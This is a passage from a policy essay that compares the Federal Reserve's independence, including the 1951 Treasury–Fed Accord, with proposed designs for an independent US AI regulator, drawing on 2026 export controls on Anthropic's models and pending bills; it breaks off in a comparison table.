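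No law required the Fed to go along with the Treasury during the war. According to Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?*, the Fed chose to do so while the protections Congress had enacted in 1935 were still in force. Marriner Eccles, then the chair, would have preferred to pay for the war with higher taxes and limit inflation with wage and price controls, but he and his colleagues decided that winning the war came first.

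The ceiling on bond rates outlasted the war by more than five years. Consumer prices rose 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947 and 9.5 percent the following year. President Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, still wanted low rates, because higher ones would hurt people who had bought government bonds during the war. A 20-year bond that pays 2.5 percent loses about 7 percent of its market value if investors can earn 3 percent elsewhere. Truman had bought bonds during the First World War and watched their value fall.

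Fed officials also doubted that they could win a fight with the Treasury. In 1947 the Board told the directors of the Philadelphia Fed, who wanted tighter credit, that the president would take any dispute with the Treasury to Congress and that the Fed's freedom of action "would in all probability be promptly terminated" (Hetzel and Leach 2001, *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*). Many officials also did not think that interest rates had much effect on inflation.

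### The dispute with Truman

The Korean War began in June 1950, and inflation picked up. On 18 August the FOMC decided to raise the rate on one-year government securities from 1.25 to 1.375 percent. Snyder immediately tried to prevent the increase by offering new 13-month notes at 1.25 percent. He assumed the Fed would have to keep rates at that level, because otherwise investors would refuse the notes and the government would fail to borrow what it needed. Instead, the Fed bought the new notes at Snyder's price and sold its other short-term securities more cheaply, which pushed market rates up.

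In late November China sent 300,000 troops into Korea, and American shoppers who expected shortages rushed to the stores. From December 1950 through February 1951, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 percent, or nearly 5 percent in three months. Truman wanted the Fed to promise publicly that it would keep the 2.5 percent ceiling. In December he wrote to Thomas McCabe, Eccles's successor as chair, that a collapse in bond prices was "exactly what Mr. Stalin wants".

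McCabe met Truman and Snyder on 17 January 1951. The next day Snyder announced that the government would keep borrowing at no more than 2.5 percent and that McCabe had agreed. McCabe told the FOMC that he had made no such commitment. A week later Eccles, still a governor, testified to Congress that the policy was turning the banking system into "an engine of inflation".

Truman then summoned the whole FOMC to the White House on 31 January, which no president had done before. As the committee prepared for the meeting, Governor James Vardaman, an old friend of Truman's, argued that at such a time the governors "ceased to be civilian officers of the government". He said he would do whatever the president asked as commander in chief. Allan Sproul, the president of the New York Fed, replied that this would make the Fed a bureau of the Treasury, which was incompatible with the duties Congress had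 given it.

At the meeting, Truman said that the country faced the greatest emergency in its history, even counting the two world wars. The committee made no promise about interest rates, but the White House announced the next morning that the committee had "pledged its support" for as long as the emergency lasted. Eccles gave newspapers the Fed's record of the meeting without consulting his colleagues. Hetzel says in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022) that the Treasury then realized Congress would not back Truman.

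The Fed told the Treasury that from 19 February 1951 it would no longer "maintain the existing situation". Treasury Secretary Snyder was in the hospital for eye surgery, so his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated the agreement announced on 4 March. Under this agreement, the Treasury–Fed Accord, the Fed would briefly support the price of five-year notes and then leave the bond market alone. It did not withdraw completely until 1953.

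The White House forced McCabe to resign and replaced him with Martin, according to Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord*. To general surprise, Martin put stable prices ahead of the Treasury's wishes.

The Fed had two advantages in this dispute that an AI authority might lack. Shoppers could see the harm from low interest rates in rising prices, and Eccles could publish what had happened at the White House. The danger from an AI system may be invisible until someone misuses it, and an official who published the record of a classified meeting could go to prison. Truman also asked the Fed to keep rates low for the length of an emergency that he would define himself. A president who wanted AI systems released quickly could cite the rivalry with China, which has no obvious end.

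### Where the Fed still shares authority

The Fed still needs the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending programs. In November 2020, Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several pandemic programs and asked the Fed to return the Treasury money backing them. The Fed said publicly that it would rather keep all the programs, but it returned the money. Elected officials have a better claim to a say in emergency lending than in interest rates, since emergency loans can cost taxpayers money and help particular borrowers.

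The Treasury also leads policy on the dollar's exchange rate. If it decides to buy or sell foreign currency, the New York Fed makes the trades, and the Treasury and the Fed have usually split the cost. The Fed has its own legal power to trade currencies, but by custom it does not work against the Treasury, partly because exchange rates affect relations with other governments.

Kevin Warsh has called for a new accord in which the Fed and the Treasury would agree on how many bonds the Fed should hold. Some supporters hope it would stop the Fed from making government debt too easy to sell. Brookings reports that Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, sees a risk that a badly written agreement would let the Treasury use the Fed's money "to bypass Congress".

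The Fed is less independent when its decisions put public money at risk or affect foreign relations. An order to delay an AI system with military uses would affect foreign relations far more than most currency trades do.

### What a president could do without the authority

As commander in chief, a president could argue that no independent agency may keep a useful AI system from the armed forces. Congress can limit which systems the military buys and how it uses them. But if an AI authority tried to veto a weapon during a war, the president would probably ignore the veto and leave the courts to rule on the dispute later.

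The president also decides, mostly by executive order, what information is secret and who may see it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced this power to the president's role as commander in chief and said courts should be reluctant to second-guess security clearance decisions unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. A president who could not fire a member of an AI authority might therefore revoke her clearance, leaving her in office but unable to read classified test results.

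Congress could try to prevent this. It has regulated secrets about nuclear weapons by statute since 1946, and it could also pass a law giving the authority's members a right to the classified information they need. A president might claim that the new law was unconstitutional, but a member who lost her clearance could at least rely on it in court.

Emergency powers have limits too. In 1952, a year after he lost his dispute with the Fed, Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories in labor disputes. Congress could strengthen an AI authority in the same way by making its procedure the only one the government may legally use to block or approve a release.

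Without such a law, a president can restrict AI systems through export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. The Trump administration did this in June 2026.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organizations, to find weaknesses in their own software. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test such models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*.

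Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

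Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that exploited a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. According to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

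The government may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified.

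### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a license if its product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

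The department regularly sends companies private letters of this kind. It has often used them to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But those letters covered particular customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. It is hard to see how a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence justifies cutting off a Canadian law firm.

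Typing a question into an AI model and reading the answer may not count as receiving an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the underlying code or technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

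The government could answer that using a model can amount to obtaining it, because a foreign company can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, a company can give a foreigner in the United States a finished program in machine-readable form without this counting as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is unclear why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing a program one.

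No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also rejected harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

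### Why legal doubts did not help the company

A judge let Lisa Cook keep working while she sued over her dismissal. Anthropic's two newest models were offline from the first evening, so the company had more to gain from negotiating than from waiting for a judge. The administration therefore got changes to a product and new commitments from the company without having to defend its legal theory.

The government influenced OpenAI without issuing an order. It asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI did so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Claims Journal reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the government had overreacted.

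Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic. In February and March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record justifying those actions "slim". This does not prove the export order had the same motive, and the request to OpenAI suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But the order was secret and gave no reasons, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

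An AI authority with all of the Fed's protections could not have stopped Lutnick's letter. Even if the authority had tested and approved Fable, the Commerce Department could have blocked the model the next day. But a president cannot use export controls to release a system that the authority has blocked. Unless Congress changed the export laws, insulating the authority would therefore limit a president who wanted to loosen restrictions on AI companies more than one who wanted to tighten them.

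Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe systems through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". A law creating such a process would also have to specify whether the Commerce Department could still act on its own.

### How much could the authority publish?

The Fed announces each interest rate decision the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases full transcripts after about five years. It is more secretive about bank supervision. It keeps its ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could cause depositors to panic. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank, along with examination documents it would normally keep secret.

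An AI authority would have to keep more secrets than the Federal Reserve does, perhaps for longer. Explaining exactly how a model had broken into a power company's network would give attackers instructions. But if the authority announced only that the model had failed its tests, the public could not tell whether the testers were careful, mistaken or under political pressure.

Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting findings into three levels of secrecy. The last column of the table, which is not part of their proposal, illustrates what each level might contain in a case like Fable's.

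| Level | Who could see it | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | How serious the weakness is and whether the company has fixed it |
| Confidential finding | The company and its evaluators | The requests that got past the safeguards |
| Classified details | People with security clearances | Which important computer networks the model could break into |

They want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because they expect officials to classify more and more if nobody has set limits. They also want a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies to brief evaluators on current threats without writing the tests for them. If the agencies became too involved, the evaluators would in effect be working for them. The government might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary if evaluators avoided classified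 subjects altogether. Foreign spies would also have good reason to target the evaluators, who would have early access to every leading company's systems.

A public rating is useful only if people know what it measures. Anthropic has proposed rating each method of getting around safeguards on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. The authority could use a similar scale but would have to do the scoring itself, since a company has a reason to score its own weaknesses leniently.

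The three-level proposal includes no rule for who would decide how secret a finding is. If the president decided, he could classify a failed test that embarrassed him or a company he favored. Congress could require the authority to publish a rating for every system it tests, even when it keeps all the details secret. People would then notice if a rating was missing. Congress could also require the authority to send the classified details to the House and Senate intelligence committees, so that someone outside the executive branch could check whether the rating was honest.

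Officials can write information down and still keep it secret. On 7 April 2026 Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent privately warned the heads of five large banks about the hacking abilities of an earlier version of Mythos. According to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026), they left no written record of the meeting and made no public statement. The article recommends that officials give the banks a confidential written summary after any such meeting. In 1951 Eccles could contradict the White House because the Fed had written down what happened. An AI authority should keep similar records of its contacts with the president, even if the public could not read them for years.

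### Two security agencies with some insulation

Congress has tried to give some security agencies some distance from the president. In 1976, after Watergate and J. Edgar Hoover's 48 years in charge of the FBI, it limited the bureau's directors to a single ten-year term. This is longer than two presidential terms, so a director can serve under several presidents. But the law does not restrict the president's power to dismiss the director.

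FBI directors have had ten-year terms since 1976, but only Robert Mueller has served a full ten years. Bill Clinton fired William Sessions in 1993 after an ethics investigation. Trump fired James Comey in 2017, while the FBI was investigating possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, resigned in January 2025, more than two years early, because Trump had made clear that he would replace him. Firing Comey hurt Trump, since it led to the appointment of a special counsel, but he still got a new director. A ten-year term for the head of an AI authority would probably also make a dismissal look unusual without preventing it.

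The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether counterterrorism programs respect people's rights, is closer to an AI testing body. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They can read classified information but cannot order an intelligence agency to do anything. In 2014 the board reported publicly that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the program the next year. An AI authority could likewise publish useful conclusions about secret matters without revealing the details.

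In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to make official decisions. Two of the dismissed members sued. The law set their terms but did not say that the president needed a reason to remove them, so they argued that the board's purpose implied this requirement. A district judge agreed in May 2025, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold in July.

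Congress could avoid some of these problems in a law for an AI testing body. The law could state explicitly that the president needs cause to remove members. That protection might survive in court if the body only tested and reported, since *Slaughter* concerned agencies with executive power. The law could also let the remaining members, or the senior staff, keep publishing test results when there are too few members for a formal vote. Otherwise a president could silence the body by dismissing a few people, without asking Congress to abolish it.

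### An override that everyone can see

If presidents are going to overrule an AI authority on national security grounds anyway, Congress could give them a legal way to do it in public. Britain and Canada have laws that let their governments publicly overrule their central banks.

The Bank of England Act 1998 let the bank set interest rates but gave the Treasury a reserve power to direct it in "extreme economic circumstances". A similar power in Canada came out of a 1961 dispute between the government and the head of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, who resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government accept final responsibility for monetary policy and openly overrule the bank if the two disagreed. Parliament put this into law in 1967.

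| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the bank | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor | The finance minister, after consulting the governor and with cabinet approval |
| When | In extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it | When the minister and the governor disagree about monetary policy |
| Publicity | The Treasury must put the order before Parliament | The minister must publish the directive immediately |
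| Time limit | 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve, and three months at most | A period stated in the directive |

By 2025, no British or Canadian government had used its power to overrule the central bank. One likely reason is that a minister who did so would take the blame for any inflation that followed. In Canada, people also expect the governor would resign, which would make the disagreement even more damaging. The threat of an override may also have changed a bank's decision in private at times, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

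Congress could let the president overrule the AI authority by signing an order that names the AI system, gives a reason and expires after 28 days. Extending the order would require an ordinary law. Congress could not copy the British rule exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot control executive decisions by votes that bypass the president.

Publishing some orders would reveal a secret, such as a plan to use a new system against an enemy's computer networks. Congress already has a procedure for such secret decisions. Before the CIA carries out a covert operation, the president must approve it in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees. An AI law could allow the same procedure when publishing an order would endanger an operation, but require the president to publish it later.

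The time limit would work better for orders whose effects can be reversed. If the Treasury forces the Bank of England to cut interest rates, the bank can raise them again three months later, although some of the inflation may remain. If a president orders the release of an AI system and the company lets people download it, nobody can get the copies back when the order expires. A mistaken order to delay a system costs the company money, but it can still release the system afterward. Congress could therefore let orders to delay a system take effect immediately, but require the president to notify Congress and wait several weeks before releasing a system that the authority had blocked.

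The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so they would have fit within a 28-day limit. But Lutnick imposed them "until further notice", in a private letter that gave no reasons. If Congress created a public override and left the export powers unchanged, a president could still stop a release by private letter. The public procedure would matter only if Congress also required the Commerce Department to use it to block any system the authority had approved.

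## How independent would the AI regulators proposed in 2026 be?

Most of the AI regulators proposed in 2026 would be far less independent than the Fed. The bills that would create the strongest powers would give them to cabinet secretaries, whom the president can dismiss at will. Supporters of an industry-run regulator want its board to be outside the president's control, but an agency he controls would review the board's decisions. One draft from April copies most of the Fed's protections, but it predates the Supreme Court's June rulings on the president's power to remove officials.

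### Supervising AI companies like banks

In a May commentary for *The Wall Street Journal*, Wharton professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) proposed that the government supervise the leading AI companies as it supervises banks. They argued that banks are too complex to govern through legislation alone and change too quickly for a one-time approval, so examiners keep watching them, often from inside the bank. *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post from A Plebe's Site that attacks the proposal, quotes their main sentence on independence: the supervisor's leaders would be "Senate-confirmed and removable by the president", while its expert staff would be "insulated from day-to-day political pressure." Industry fees could fund the supervisor.

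If a president replaced the head of the agency, the new head would inherit the examiners' knowledge and files but would not have to act on them. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress may protect such staff.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that Congress prohibit companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings, question employees at any level, and learn about systems that a company used internally but had never announced. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's license.

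Wills admits that officials with this much discretion may use it arbitrarily, or may go easy on an industry that could hire them at much higher salaries. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk, a test he thinks frontier AI meets. His summary does not cover who would appoint or dismiss the supervisors. This matters more for supervision than for most regulation, because a president who controlled the supervisors might delay a product without showing that the company had broken a specific rule.

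### Why bank supervisors miss problems

The blogger's best objection is that examiners failed to prevent several bank failures in 2023. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Fed governor, makes a more careful version of this criticism. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in spring 2023 were three of the four largest in US history, not adjusting for inflation. Members of Congress, bank trade groups and the banking agencies themselves put much of the blame on supervision.

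The supervisors' mistakes at these banks continued for several years, under agency leaders appointed by both Republican and Democratic presidents. Tarullo concludes that supervision is likely to fail when an agency's leaders want a light touch, but is also prone to serious failures when they want to be tough. If he is right, insulating an AI authority from the president would solve only part of the problem.

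He traces the failures partly to Congress, which has never specified how safe banks should be. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators try to limit it by setting rules for things they can measure, such as how much capital a bank holds. Examiners are supposed to notice the dangers these rules miss. Their superiors can't easily tell whether they are doing this well, because the evidence is inside the bank. Agencies respond by giving examiners more detailed instructions, which can discourage them from using their judgment. An AI authority would probably have the same difficulties.

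Tarullo warns against drawing broad conclusions from three banks. The successes of supervision are also hard to count, since the public seldom hears about a bank that stayed open because an examiner intervened in time. He suggests that AI tools may eventually be the best way to help examiners. An AI authority that took this advice might have to rely on systems built by the companies it was overseeing.

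Recent changes at the Fed show that its legal protections do little to insulate supervision, since President Trump did not have to win the Cook case to get these changes. Tarullo describes a lighter approach by Trump's appointees to the banking agencies and cites an October 2025 report that the Fed would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent.

The history of bank supervision also shows why a regulator needs moderate penalties as well as severe ones. After 1863, federal examiners could demand that a bank change an imprudent practice, but their main legal power was to close the bank, which they could do only if it had also broken the law. Closing a bank reduced the supply of credit, so examiners often tolerated violations. In 1966 Congress gave the banking agencies the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices and to remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI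 authority whose only penalty was to halt all of a company's work would probably hesitate to use it too.

### An industry body under a government agency

Other proposals would have AI companies regulate one another under government oversight, as stockbrokers do through FINRA. Thomas (2026) argued for this in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reasoning that AI companies neglect safety because each fears falling behind, and that rules binding all of them would remove the fear. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which can fine firms or expel them from the business. It can make minor rule changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

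A month after *Slaughter*, Thomas (2026) concluded in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that any supervising agency would now be under political control. He looks for independence in the industry body's board, because only the board, not the president, could dismiss its members. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three (FINRA has 12 independent and 10 industry governors). An independent candidate would need the support of a majority of each group to join the board.

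The last requirement would give the companies a lot of power. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block any independent candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the requirement might favor candidates whom the companies expect to be lenient.

The supervising agency would have still more power. It would approve the body's rules and budget and hear appeals. It could also veto new independent governors, write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one, and punish companies directly. Thomas would build this agency out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and keep it in the Commerce Department. He expects it to follow the party in power, so he would confine its changes to subjects listed in the law, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes. These limits would slow down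 a president who wanted control, but the president could still have the agency reject strict rules, or veto governors until the board offered someone he liked.

Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make the body less dependent on a handful of AI companies. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of spending, for example, would raise $100 million a year. That would pay for 100 engineers at $1 million each, Thomas's rough benchmark for a good engineer, but would leave nothing for computers or offices.

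In June, Google endorsed the FINRA structure in its framework for federal policy. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan.

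Thomas complains that these plans leave out most of the details that would determine whether the regulator worked, including who would check that companies complied. He also doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it knows industry bodies well but has neither the technical experts nor the secure facilities to test AI models for cyber or biological threats.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

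The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the government to take over an industry body gradually. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chair of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. But the exchanges and dealers did not always police themselves well, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or review many more of their rules and penalties. An AI body that could keep a company's model off the market would need close government supervision from the start, for the constitutional reasons raised in the *Alpine* case. Cato argues that this supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid.

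Cato would instead create several small private bodies, each attached to an agency that already deals with the relevant danger. The one for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, so that companies could not just choose the most lenient. The private bodies would do the testing and auditing, but a federal agency would make, or promptly review, any decision to block a model. Presidents would therefore have less influence over routine tests but full control over the decisions they cared about most.

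Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, worry more about influence from the companies than from the president. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Giving public members a majority on the board may not be enough, because those members can develop conflicts of interest. Companies also decide what outside evaluators may see for each release.

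They would deal with this by splitting the work three ways. Groups that took no money from AI companies would define what counts as safe. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions such as RAND would carry out the evaluations with partners from civil society. Companies would also promise funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes a firmer position in *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, where it says AI companies should advise on safety standards but the government must ultimately set them.

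Thomas's plan already requires government approval for every rule, so it partly meets ARI's demand. But it would make the board more independent of the president by giving AI companies some of its seats. Bankers lost that kind of influence over the choice of Reserve Bank presidents in 2010.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it through appropriations. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, companies would have to submit their most capable models for testing before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model's release. Companies would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, a company could release the model anyway.

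The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. A president or Congress could therefore weaken the requirement without overruling any findings, by cutting CAISI's staff. CAISI would then miss more deadlines, and companies could release more models before it had finished testing them. OpenAI's plan doesn't give CAISI its own income, as the Fed has, to prevent this.

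OpenAI would keep CAISI close to elected officials because, it argues, representative government should decide how fast AI advances. It wants CAISI to supply the information for that decision. But even an adviser needs some protection if its advice might embarrass the official it reports to.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, refers to the regulator only as the "Agency" and does not say who would appoint or remove its leaders or who would fund it. It focuses more on limiting the agency's powers, and offers lawmakers a choice of ways to do this. In one version, the agency could act only after a specific violation, for example if a company had not published a required report or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of a model's danger would not be enough. After a violation, it could seek fines, a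 ban on new releases until the company fixed the problem, or limits on models already in use.

The agency might also have to ask a court for these penalties. In an emergency, it could get a temporary order that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic adds that no company should gain or suffer for reasons unrelated to its models. Like a tribunal, these rules would do more to restrain a president who wanted to punish a company than one who told the agency to ignore violations.

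The outside evaluators might be more independent than the agency. Each large AI company would have to hire at least one evaluator, give it access to the company's most capable models, and let it publish a review. A president who controlled the agency could not easily suppress that review. Anthropic recognizes that companies would look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to companies at random. An industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depended on a single company. The ratings would give the government some influence over the evaluators, though less than it would have over its own staff.

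### The closest copy of the Fed

Lumiere's draft of 15 April 2026 would create a Federal AI Safety Commission, which could decide whether to certify frontier models before their release. The Senate would confirm its seven members, who would serve staggered fourteen-year terms. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Fees from AI companies would fund the commission, and an inspector general would report on it directly to Congress.

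The commission would be more insulated than the Fed's Board in two respects. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the members would elect their own chair. But its income would be less secure than the Fed's, because the money would come from the companies the commission regulated.

Lumiere, a private author, relied on earlier Supreme Court decisions that had left removal protection for multimember commissions in place. After *Slaughter*, a court would probably strike down that protection in Lumiere's draft, because certifying models is a form of licensing. Lumiere calls the draft a starting point for negotiation.

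### What the White House set up

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and includes internal and external reviews of the companies' work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". Companies can still change their minds, so the accord does not solve the problem of broken promises that led governments to insulate central banks.

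Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent to the list.

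The force will coordinate federal policy and review how agencies learn about hacks and other AI failures. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and the president can dismiss any of its leaders at will, which since *Slaughter* includes Ferguson.

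Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how FINRA works. Bessent's presence may also help the FINRA plan. But Clayton has rejected calls for a pause in AI development, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Creating a body with the power to block releases would therefore require a change of policy as well as a new law.

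### What the bills would do

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a company's work, and would require safety assessments, independent audits and reports of AI incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The president can fire either secretary at will. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build new ones, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Neither change would make the commerce secretary more independent.

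The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. A new cabinet department would have to approve other advanced systems before release. It could also order companies to modify dangerous systems, disconnect them from the internet or make them inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

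The president could dismiss the secretary who ran this department, but the bill would restrain him by halting advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Leaving the department understaffed would therefore prolong the pause, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would speed up releases. To end the pause, he would have to staff the department, though he could choose people who would approve almost anything. Congress could use the same method in a milder law that keeps a model off the market until someone has tested it.

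At least one new senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, wants a regulator closer to the Fed. El-Sayed, who was elected in November, has proposed an independent AI safety agency as part of a broader framework.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have an obvious reason to want an AI authority that Trump can't control, but he could veto the bill that created it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

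### The designs compared

The table includes the Fed for comparison. "Not specified" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

| Design | Leaders and terms | Who can remove them | Funding | Main power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Seven governors, 14 years | President, for cause | Its own income | Sets interest rates, with five Reserve Bank presidents | Congress, by law |
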